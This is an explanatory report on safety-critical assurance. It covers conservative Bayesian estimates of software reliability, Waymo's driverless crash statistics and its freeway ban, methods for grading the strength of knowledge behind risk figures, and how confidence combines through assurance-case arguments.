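P(next demand fails) = (1 − θ) × x × (1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − x)ⁿ]

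The engineers now look for the x that makes this as large as possible. A tiny x does little harm because the system would hardly ever fail. A large x does little harm either, since a system that bad would almost certainly have failed during the tests. The worst value is in between, where the derivative of the expression with respect to x is zero:

n × x / (1 − x) = 1 + [(1 − θ)/θ] × (1 − x)ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the solution is x ≈ 0.00104, or about one failure in 960 demands. A system that fails this often survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.354, so:

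P(next demand fails) ≈ (0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.354) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.354) ≈ 0.00004

Spreading the 10 per cent doubt over several values of x can't give a worse answer than the worst single value, because the result would be a weighted average of the answers for each value. The uniform prior gives 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001, which is 25 times higher than this worst case. So the prior confidence makes the same 1,000 successes much more reassuring, even with the least favourable assumption about faulty systems.

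Most of this improvement comes from θ, as the worst-case results for 1,000 failure-free demands show:

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Worst-case chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|
| None | No useful limit |
| 50% | 0.00028 |
| 90% | 0.00004 |
| 99% | 0.000004 |

A sceptic with no prior confidence in the system could insist that it fails on almost every demand and has been lucky so far. Such luck is extremely improbable over 1,000 successes, but her stated beliefs don't allow for the possibility that the system is any better.

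The least favourable belief also depends on the question. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concerns confidence that the failure probability is below a limit, and defines the worst-case prior as the one that gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. For the one-in-1,000 claim, that prior puts all 10 per cent of the doubt just above the limit. After 1,000 successes, confidence in the claim is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368), or about 96 per cent. The plant's manager can therefore correctly say both that the average chance of failure on the next demand is at most 0.00004 and that there is up to a 4 per cent chance that her particular system misses its target.

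### What could justify the 90 per cent?

The engineers can't use the 1,000 tests to justify it, because they would be counting the tests twice. They need other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want reasons to trust the specification and the proof tool.

The builder's history could also help. Suppose the same team has delivered 50 similar shutdown systems with the same methods, and five turned out to contain faults. A reasonable first estimate of the chance that the new system has no faults would then be about 90 per cent. But some of the other 45 may contain faults that haven't shown up yet, and the new system may be harder to build than the old ones.

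Strong prior confidence is easier to defend for a simple system. For driverless cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes basing this confidence on safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. These subsystems can be built without machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The shutdown software is similarly simple, but the same argument would not work for the software that interprets a busy street.

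Fault-freeness is a property of the design, so the calculation doesn't account for sensors wearing out. Assessors can allow for this by replacing the zero failure probability with a small one that they believe is the lowest the system can achieve, as the 2022 work on correlated tests does.

### Starting with limited use

Most new systems enter service gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that on the first day an aircraft maker needs confidence only in the first few months of flying by the first few aircraft. As experience accumulates, it supports predictions for a larger fleet. They call this bootstrapping, and suggest that as few as 10,000 hours of initial testing might be adequate if prior confidence is strong.

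The shutdown example shows why a short horizon helps. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the engineers can calculate the chance that the next m demands will also pass without failure:

| Next demands | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure, 90% prior confidence, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 93% |

These chances depend mainly on how long the future period is compared with the past record. Once the system has survived 10,000 demands, the worst-case chance of surviving another 10,000 rises from 93 to 97 per cent. A builder could therefore install the system at one plant, then five, then fifty, using each group's record to support the next step.

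Starting with a small deployment limits the number of people who depend on a system while doubt is greatest, and gives the builder a chance to find faults before it is widely used, though it doesn't make the system itself less faulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for driverless cars, in which developers tie each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a fixed period.

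A single failure can undo the argument because it proves that the system has a fault. The 90 per cent confidence that the system is fault-free drops to zero, and only the least favourable possibility remains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the guaranteed chance of further failure-free operation then also becomes zero, unless the assessor had already stated more detailed beliefs about how often a faulty system would fail. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, confidence would recover after enough further successes, but in the conservative one there are cases where it never does.

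Updates also invalidate the inference from past experience. Restarting the count for each new version is the safest response, but it means repeating a lot of work when software changes every month. Researchers have developed methods for carrying over some of the old record. One requires developers to assume that the change made the system better. They have to support this assumption with evidence about the change, because many updates introduce new faults.

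A new environment has a similar effect. Suppose the plant switches to a different chemical, and a tenth of the surges it produces arise in a way the system has never encountered. If the system fails on all of those, it will fail on at least one demand in ten, no matter how many thousands of surges it handled with the old chemical.

### The record of a driverless car fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes one of the largest records of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and adjusts the human figures to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

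| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The evidence is strongest for injuries in general. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes causing injury, against more than 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply only about three, against 58 for human drivers. With three events, a 95 per cent interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is still likely to be at least 85 per cent if the human figure is right.

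Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show how they compare with human drivers on deaths alone. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence that a system's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, which is about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has almost reached that distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths and a system that never changes. In the notes to its previous edition, Waymo said it had driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that this is still true. Showing that the death rate is 80 per cent lower would take five times the distance, or about 1.4 billion miles without a death. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would need more than five years to drive that far.

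Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. It uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file and lets others download the data, but no rule requires it to disclose its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results as 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, than human drivers. Crash rates were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin they were 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample. This is valuable support, but it isn't fully independent, because Waymo voluntarily supplied the mileage, as IIHS acknowledges in *Waymo's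 driverless cars crash less often than people*.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage may mostly reflect modern automatic braking. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for recent car models over about 25 million miles. This addresses the objection about old cars fairly well, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

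Waymo also pools data from every version of its software and hardware. The company argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, which is true, but the pooled rate describes a series of systems and could hide a bad update for a while. For each new version, Waymo relies on a safety case that it prepares before release, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

A good record in one environment may provide little evidence about safety in a new one. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, but the company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. Then three cars entered a closed construction zone near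 Burlingame, and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in its injury statistics even if those covered freeways. The regulator still counted them as failures, because a car that drives into a work zone could easily kill someone. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the ban will last until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive safely on freeways. Waymo continues to operate on surface streets, where it has driven its 271 million miles.

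## How can the strength of knowledge be assessed?

Suppose two engineers each tell a plant manager that a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when the plant needs it. One calculated the figure from decades of maintenance records and the other guessed. Because the figures are identical, the manager needs a separate judgement of the strength of knowledge behind each one. Risk analysts have proposed several methods for making that judgement. These methods are good at exposing weaknesses in the knowledge behind a number, but there is little evidence that different people using them would reach the same grade.

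### Four criteria and three grades

*Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) proposed the criteria that most later work builds on. It expresses a probability as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given the analyst's background knowledge K. K includes assumptions, past data and understanding of the phenomena involved.

Flage and Aven give the example of the risk of an explosion on an offshore gas platform. To estimate the chance that a leak ignites, the analyst has to predict how the gas will spread, but the only practical model is crude and she has little confidence in it. She still has to state one probability, and readers can't tell from it that the model was crude. Flage and Aven want her to report the spread of gas as an "uncertainty factor" next to the probability. They make a similar point about the number of people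 near the leak, which varies so much that an analysis using the average may be very wrong on the day of the accident.

| What the assessor considers | Strong knowledge (all of these) | Weak knowledge (any of these) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | People understand the phenomena well, and the models predict accurately enough | People don't understand them well, and models are missing or predict poorly |
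| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | No agreement |

Knowledge between these extremes is moderate, for example when people understand a phenomenon well but have only a crude model of it. Flage and Aven graded uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant. Aven and others later reversed the scale to grade the strength of knowledge instead.

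Flage and Aven also consider how sensitive the conclusion is to each uncertain factor. Sensitivity is significant if a fairly small change in the factor would alter the conclusion, for example about whether the risk exceeds an acceptable limit. It is minor if only an unrealistically large change would do so. Engineers may know very little about how the warning lamp on the shutdown system's control panel ages, but this hardly matters if the software closes the valves without anyone looking at the lamp.

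### Should one weak point decide the grade?

In *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, Goerlandt and Reniers (2017) argue that assessors could interpret these rules differently. They imagine a case with reasonable assumptions and broad expert agreement, but no data and a poor model. One assessor might call the knowledge weak because it meets at least one condition for weakness, while another might call it moderate because it seems to lie between weak and strong.

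Flage and Aven answered by grading each of the four criteria separately and letting the lowest grade decide. With three possible grades for each criterion, there are 81 combinations. Only one is strong overall, 15 are moderate and 65 are weak. (Goerlandt and Reniers give 16 and 64, which seems to be a slip.)

This removes one ambiguity, but Goerlandt and Reniers doubt that the lowest grade should always decide. They think many analysts would call the knowledge strong despite poor data if the model, assumptions and expert agreement were all strong. The rule can also penalise extra work. An analyst who has strong data, assumptions and expert agreement but uses no model gets a strong grade, which falls to weak if she adds a crude model.

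The rule makes sense when the conclusion needs every kind of support. If nobody understands how a new chemical attacks the pressure sensors, expert agreement about the sensors' lifetime gives little support. The rule makes less sense when one kind of support can replace another, since plentiful field data may justify a failure rate without any model. Analysts could avoid the crude-model problem by grading only what their figure depends on, which would leave out a model used as a rough cross-check.

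The grade matters more when analysts use it to adjust the risk level. Aven has suggested that a risk resting on moderate or weak knowledge can move up one category, from low to medium or from medium to high. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that 80 of the 81 combinations would trigger this increase. In a table of three risk levels and three grades of knowledge, five of the nine cells are then high risk and only one is low. A poorly understood medium risk gets the same label as a well-understood high risk, although the first may need more study and the second a new design. Reporting the risk and the strength of knowledge side by side seems better.

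### How far could an assumption fail?

A manager who is told only that an assumption is "reasonable" doesn't know what would happen if it were wrong. Aven introduced assumption deviation risk in 2013 to deal with this. Analysts estimate how far reality could depart from the assumption, how likely that is and what would follow, and then judge how strong their knowledge is behind those estimates.

Suppose the engineers at the chemical plant assume one dangerous pressure surge a year, and so expect one missed shutdown per 1,000 years. If the highest acceptable rate is one per 500 years, the number of surges could double before the plant exceeded its limit, so the margin is 100 per cent. The engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a planned change in production will cause three surges a year. That would be a deviation of 200 per cent, twice the margin, and would raise the expected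 rate to one missed shutdown every 333 years. The manager would then want to know whether the engineers based the 20 per cent on trials of the new process or on informal discussion.

Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, applied this idea to ten assumptions about flooding at a nuclear power plant, using a risk model from the French operator EDF. If R = f(p₁, …, pₙ) is the calculated risk and an assumption affects the first m probabilities, the margin μ is the solution of:

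f((1 + μ)p₁, …, (1 + μ)pₘ, pₘ₊₁, …, pₙ) = the safety limit

They raised all the affected probabilities by the same percentage until the total risk reached the limit, then compared this margin with the deviation that EDF's experts expected.

Four of the ten assumptions were classed as very critical, four as not very critical and two as not critical. One of the very critical assumptions was that analysts can estimate the probability of extreme floods by extrapolating from observed river flows to flows that have never occurred. The experts thought this had a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, with a deviation of 50 per cent against a margin of only 24 per cent. They rated their knowledge behind this judgement as strong, so they had good grounds for doubting the assumption.

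Another assumption was that operators cannot predict or filter out the debris that blocks the plant's cooling water during a flood. The experts thought this was probably false, because operators had noticed and dealt with such a blockage before. But if it was false, the plant would be safer than modelled, so the assumption was not very critical even though the experts' knowledge was weak.

Pessimistic assumptions like this one can do more harm when someone has to choose between two options. If engineers assume the worst about a new shutdown system but use a realistic estimate for the old one, they may keep the old system even though it is more dangerous. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues therefore consider errors in both directions when comparing options.

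The researchers set an artificial safety limit for the illustration, so the results don't show that the plant is unsafe. They also varied one assumption at a time, so several modest errors could together push the result past the limit even if none looks critical on its own. And they could only include assumptions that change a number in the model, so if the model leaves out a way for water to enter the building, the margins won't reflect it.

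### Scores and weights

A full risk model for a nuclear plant contains thousands of events, too many for experts to discuss one by one. In *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge supporting risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues (2020) therefore first build a smaller model from the main contributors to the risk. They divide strength of knowledge into assumptions, data and understanding of the phenomena, and break these down further until experts can score each item against written guidelines. A weighted average of the scores gives a grade for each event, and a weighted average of the event grades gives a grade for the whole model. They applied the method to nuclear plant models of two hazard groups, external flooding and internal events.

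The flooding study described above contains a worked example of similar scoring. Experts gave each of five criteria a score from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). They chose the weights by comparing the criteria two at a time and saying which mattered more. For the assumption about debris, the scores were:

| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of assumptions | 0.13 | 1 |
| Reliable data | 0.13 | 2 |
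| Understanding of the phenomena | 0.42 | 1 |
| Agreement among peers | 0.16 | 1 |
| Competence of the experts | 0.16 | 2 |

The weighted average is 1.29, so the knowledge here was weak. Scores up to 1.6 count as weak, scores above 2.3 as strong, and scores in between as moderate.

A weighted average lets strong scores make up for weak ones. If the data scored 1 and everything else scored 3, the total would be 2.74, well within the strong range. Goerlandt and Reniers might welcome that, since they objected to letting poor data decide the grade. But if understanding of the phenomena scored 1 and everything else scored 3, the total would still be 2.16, or moderate, partly because the experts were competent and agreed about something they understood poorly.

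The assessment is also limited because it grades a simplified model. In the flooding study, that model contained ten basic events and reproduced about 68 per cent of the total calculated risk, so a good grade would not cover the knowledge behind the other third.

### Objectivity instead of reasonableness

Haugen rejects summed scores. He also thinks assessors shouldn't rely on what seems "very reasonable", a phrase from the Flage–Aven criteria, because that feeling depends largely on what the assessor already believes. For example, an engineer who has worked with reliable sensors for thirty years will find it very reasonable to assume that the next one will be reliable too.

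He proposes to measure strength of knowledge by objectivity, because an objective inquiry is more likely to arrive at the truth. He takes the idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas's book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), and divides objectivity into three categories:

- **How people produce the artefacts**, such as test logs and system descriptions. An assessor of the shutdown system would check whether the test equipment recorded every run automatically or an engineer typed in the results.
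- **How people reason about the artefacts**, including their interests and their independence from the developer. The engineer who interprets the log might lose a bonus if the plant opens late.
- **How experts check one another.** Haugen thinks their agreement counts for more if they have different but relevant skills, so a chemist, a programmer and a plant operator make a better panel than three programmers.

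These questions, especially the ones about interests, probe deeper than asking whether an assumption seems reasonable. But Haugen sets no threshold for strong knowledge and gives no graded example. Assessors also have to judge whether a method was suitable and whether a panel was diverse enough, and their prior beliefs can influence those judgements too. His approach is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for comparing two claims.

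### Conditions for treating a claim as true

A stricter version comes from Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*. Most of them work with Haugen at DNV, and Flage is a co-author. They believe the original criteria need refining for claims in an assurance case, and replace them with four others:

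- **Direction:** the evidence consistently favours one answer, there is enough of it, and people have actively looked for evidence against that answer.
- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and hidden assumptions.
- **Source:** the people who supplied the evidence are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
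- **Method:** the people who gathered the evidence correctly used a recognised method, or independent experts have approved a new one.

If all four hold, assessors may treat the claim as true or false, depending on whether the evidence supports or contradicts it. If any fails, the claim normally takes a third value, "uncertain". Hafver and colleagues then propagate this value up through the argument.

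As an exception, assessors may assume an uncertain claim if someone can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. They may also make the whole case conditional on someone else keeping the claim true.

Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. They suppose there is strong evidence that it finds cracks as well as human experts looking at the same images. They are also willing to assume that the photographs cover every area the experts would have inspected in person, because the operator can check this. But experts might find more cracks on a real structure than in pictures of it. Because this doubt is unresolved, the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

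### Grading two claims about the shutdown system

The Flage–Aven and Hafver criteria can lead to opposite assessments. The first example is the claim that the shutdown software fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The builder reports no failures in 2,995 varied simulated surges. The surges match the plant's records, engineers understand the physics well, and the plant's experts agree with the builder. However, no outsider has watched the tests or seen the raw log.

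Another example is the claim that the pressure sensors stay accurate for a year in a new chemical. An independent laboratory followed a standard method, exposed 500 sensors to the chemical for a year and looked hard for errors, but found none. Experts accept the result, but nobody knows how the chemical acts on the sensors' coating, and no model predicts it.

| Criterion | Software claim | Sensor claim |
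|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assumptions | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable data | Yes | Yes |
| Expert agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Good understanding and models | Yes | No |
| **Flage–Aven grade** | **Strong** | **Weak** |
| Direction | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretation | Yes | Yes |
| Source | No | Yes |
| Method | Yes | Yes |
| **Hafver result** | **Uncertain** | **True** |

Hafver's result is safer for the software claim. A suspicious assessor could also reach it with the Flage–Aven criteria by judging the builder's data unreliable, but those criteria don't prompt her to ask who produced the data. The remedy is also fairly quick, since an independent laboratory could repeat the tests in about fifty hours.

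The sensor claim is harder to judge. A year-long test of 500 sensors is good evidence for a claim that covers one year, even if nobody can explain the result. But if the claim covers ten years, the lack of an explanation matters a great deal, because slow damage to the coating might only show in the third year. Applying Hafver's interpretation criterion should reveal this problem, but only if the assessor thinks of it.

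The engineers could use Hafver's exception for the longer claim. If technicians compare the sensors with a reference gauge every month and replace any that drift, the engineers can assume that the sensors will stay accurate. This wouldn't work for the software claim because, with only one real demand a year, the plant could run for decades without anyone noticing that the software fails once in 50 demands.

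### Doesn't a probability already express knowledge?

Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief might find these grades unnecessary. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2018), an expert group of the Society for Risk Analysis, explain in *Risk Analysis* that assigning an event a probability of 0.1 means being as uncertain about it as about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. That comparison already reflects the assessor's knowledge. If the manager has to decide today and can't learn more, it isn't obvious why two equal probabilities should lead her to different choices.

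New evidence changes the two engineers' estimates by different amounts. Suppose the engineer with the maintenance records has seen 10 failures in 100,000 demands, and her belief about the valve's failure rate follows a Beta(10, 99,990) distribution. The engineer who guessed has a vaguer belief, Beta(0.1, 999.9), with the same mean of 1 in 10,000. If the valve fails on its next demand, the first engineer's estimate rises only slightly, to about 1 in 9,100, while the second engineer's rises to about 1 in 910. A manager who knew this in advance might delay her decision until the second engineer had more data.

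The engineers could report their whole distributions, or an interval such as 0.1 to 0.2, which Aven and colleagues accept for assessors who can't justify being more precise. Either would be much better than a single number, but the engineer who guessed the failure rate presumably guessed the distribution too. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* adds that a probability can depend on assumptions that nobody has stated, such as a belief about how the system works. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, Challenges, and Directions of Development for the Issue of Representing Uncertainty*, also question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. The Society for Risk Analysis group therefore recommends adding a description of the knowledge behind the numbers, such as a list of assumptions and a judgement of its strength.

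Grading only partly solves this problem, because assessors have to rely on their existing knowledge to judge how strong that knowledge is. An analyst in the 1970s who believed that doctors understood the effects of diving would probably have graded that knowledge as strong. If assessors list their assumptions, an outsider can at least challenge them.

The Danish Emergency Management Agency publishes Denmark's National Risk Profile every three or four years and recommends it to public bodies and companies as a starting point for their own planning. For the 2022 edition, the agency collected opinions from experts in more than a dozen government bodies and rated the consequences of threats on a scale from serious to extreme. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, found no indication in the profile of how strong the knowledge behind any of the ratings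 was. Denmark has plenty of experience of storms and animal diseases, but much less of nuclear accidents or severe space weather. A hospital or water company reading the profile can't tell which ratings are based on a long record and which are closer to speculation.

Taarup argues that this could lead organisations to prepare for the wrong threats. He studied one published report and didn't show that any organisation had done so. His evidence establishes that readers lack the information, but not how much harm this does.

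### When experts or raters disagree

Experts can also agree and be wrong. The Danish agency prepared its 2022 profile during the Covid-19 pandemic and gave highly infectious diseases the most extreme rating for consequences. Taarup suspects that the rating reflected recent experience more than the outlook for the next five years. The rating may have been right, but if every expert had just lived through the same pandemic, their agreement would add little support for it.

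Agreement is strong evidence only if the experts could easily have disagreed. Suppose five reviewers examine the shutdown system, and each has an 80 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they work independently, unanimous approval is 1,024 times as likely when the system is safe as when it isn't. If all five accept the same simulation report, and the report has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the ratio is only 4. Both panels meet the Flage–Aven criterion of "broad agreement" equally well. Haugen's preference for mixed skills helps, but a chemist and a programmer who read the same flawed report can still make the same mistake.

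Much less is known about whether people agree when they grade the strength of knowledge. No published study appears to have given several raters the same claims and measured how often their grades matched. Goerlandt and Reniers think large differences are plausible because people interpret phrases such as "much reliable data" differently, and they cite research showing that people vary in what they mean by words like "probable". In intelligence analysis, trained raters who scored reports against fixed standards agreed poorly as individuals, but averages over groups of at least three were far more consistent. That suggests using several raters, though the finding may not apply to safety claims.

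Grading rules that depend on every criterion are especially vulnerable to disagreement between raters. If two raters agree on each of four criteria 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all four only 66 per cent of the time. When the other criteria are strong, one borderline disagreement is enough to change the overall grade.

Even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't show that the grades are valid, since the raters could all be influenced by the same irrelevant features. Researchers could test the grades by collecting estimates with similar probabilities but different grades and checking whether those based on strong knowledge turned out to be more accurate. This would take a very long time for failures that happen once in 10,000 demands, but researchers could start with more frequent events such as sensor faults or late deliveries.

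Until someone does this, a single word such as "strong" is a poor way to report the strength of knowledge to a manager. In earlier work, Goerlandt and Reniers kept the grades for different kinds of evidence separate. If each grade also came with a reason, the manager could see that two raters agree about the valve's design but disagree about whether its maintenance records are complete. The manager could then send someone to check the records.

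## How does confidence pass from the evidence to the main safety claim?

Engineers rarely have direct evidence for a claim such as "the shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands". They use test logs, code reviews and sensor records to support smaller claims, then argue from those to the main claim. Doubts about the smaller claims can add up, and each step in the argument may introduce new ones, so the main claim can be weakly supported even when the evidence is strong. Researchers disagree about whether engineers should try to calculate how much confidence is lost, and different calculations can give very different answers from the same figures.

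### How small doubts add up

Suppose the safety of the shutdown system depends on 20 subclaims, for example that the sensors are accurate, the software has no faults and the valves close fully. All 20 have to be true, and the engineers are 99 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change anyone's confidence in the others, confidence in all 20 together is:

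0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the engineers can't justify independence, they can only add up the doubts. In the worst case the doubts never coincide, so there is a separate 1 per cent chance that each subclaim is the false one:

1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.80

In the best case, the subclaims are all true or all false together, and confidence stays at 99 per cent. If engineers don't know how the doubts are related, they can guarantee only 80 per cent confidence in the main claim. To guarantee 99 per cent, they would need 99.95 per cent confidence in every subclaim.

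Confidence can also fall when an argument has only one subclaim. In an example from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors are 80 per cent confident that a test campaign covered enough of the code. They multiply this by 0.95 because good coverage doesn't quite prove what they want to know about the code, and by 0.90 for their confidence in a side claim about the conditions for this step of the argument. The result is 68.4 per cent.

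Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout an argument. They no longer recommend this in general, because the calculated confidence keeps falling as the argument gains levels and hardly reflects how its parts fit together. But if the main claim depends on 20 subclaims all being true, the low figure is correct, and a formula that gave a higher one would hide the doubt.

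### Assurance 2.0 puts numbers last

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases. Assessors check the logic of the argument, then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes both checks and a number would be useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby check the logic of an argument by looking at whether its steps fit together. If one step needs the subclaim "the valves close within two seconds" and the tests show only that the software sends the command within two seconds, the argument has a gap. They also want each step to be deductive wherever possible, which means that the conclusion must be true if the subclaims and the side claim are. They dislike steps that merely make the conclusion likely, because each contains an unstated doubt. For instance, a step from "we have dealt with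 each hazard" to "the system is safe" needs a side claim that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father might accept that Tim is a safe driver because Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation and has nothing unusual happening in his life. These points are reassuring, but it isn't clear that they are enough. They would have specialists write and review a separate theory of driving safety among young men, explaining which facts about a driver matter and why. The father's argument would then cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim. This keeps the argument short, and other parents could use the same theory.

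The search for defeaters starts once there is an argument to challenge. In the software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, a reviewer who disagrees with a step attaches a defeater to it, such as "this justification overlooks power cuts". The engineers then have to refute the defeater, accept it as a residual doubt, or change the argument or the system. They record their response so that a later reviewer with the same concern can find it.

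Engineers may accept a residual doubt only if the risk is negligible, and they have to consider such doubts together. For example, a program that analyses code may produce warnings it can't resolve, which people have to review. Each review carries a small risk of error, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

The goal is indefeasible justification, which means answering reasonable objections until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby use this standard to decide when to stop working on a case. It doesn't require certainty, since premises need only enough support to be accepted as true. Whether a case appears to meet the standard also depends on who is looking for doubts, because a team that has never heard of a type of fault won't raise it as an objection.

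Numbers can help after this, for example to show which part of an argument most needs work, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

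### The right formula depends on how the subclaims are related

In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method, assessors imagine all the ways the main claim could be false and weight each by how likely they think it is. They then ask how many each subclaim rules out, taking the weights into account. Two subclaims may rule out the same possibilities or different ones, so the assessors also need to know how much the two sets overlap.

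Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging code that they switched off but that a fault could activate. They have 95 per cent confidence in this from testing and 90 per cent from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two methods are independent, static analysis should remove 90 per cent of the doubt that testing leaves:

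1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.995

So the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. But the engineers are only 90 per cent confident in the side claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the two figures, which brings confidence down to about 89.5 per cent.

This result is odd, because testing alone gave 95 per cent. Even if static analysis repeated exactly what testing had shown, the engineers would have lost nothing by doing it. A fairer calculation would use 99.5 per cent if the methods are independent and 95 per cent if they overlap completely:

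(0.90 × 0.995) + (0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.99

Multiplying by the confidence in the side claim makes sense when the whole step fails if that claim is false, but it lowers confidence too much when the side claim only concerns independence.

Independence matters more when each piece of support is weak. With two subclaims at 49 per cent each, the formula for independent support gives 74 per cent. The true figure is 49 per cent if the two rule out exactly the same possibilities, and 98 per cent if they rule out entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors who don't know the overlap should try several assumptions and investigate further if the answer changes much.

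They use a weighted average when each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem. In their example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from a second hazard alone and 10 per cent from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence that the system deals with each part is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively:

(0.60 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.905

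Confidence of 99 per cent that the parts are separate and complete reduces this to 89.6 per cent.

The average is appropriate if the main claim is that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises next. If the claim is that it can cope with all of them, confidence can't exceed the 80 per cent for the weakest part, and it is about 68 per cent if the three parts are independent. For the shutdown system, averaging confidence in the 20 subclaims gives 99 per cent, while multiplying gives 82 per cent. Assessors therefore have to settle what the main claim means before they choose a formula.

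Bloomfield and Rushby show how much this choice matters with three subclaims at 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, assuming the earlier ones are true | 76% |
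| Separate parts of equal importance | Average | 85% |
| Separate parts with weights of 50, 30 and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Same support, complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Diverse and independent support | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

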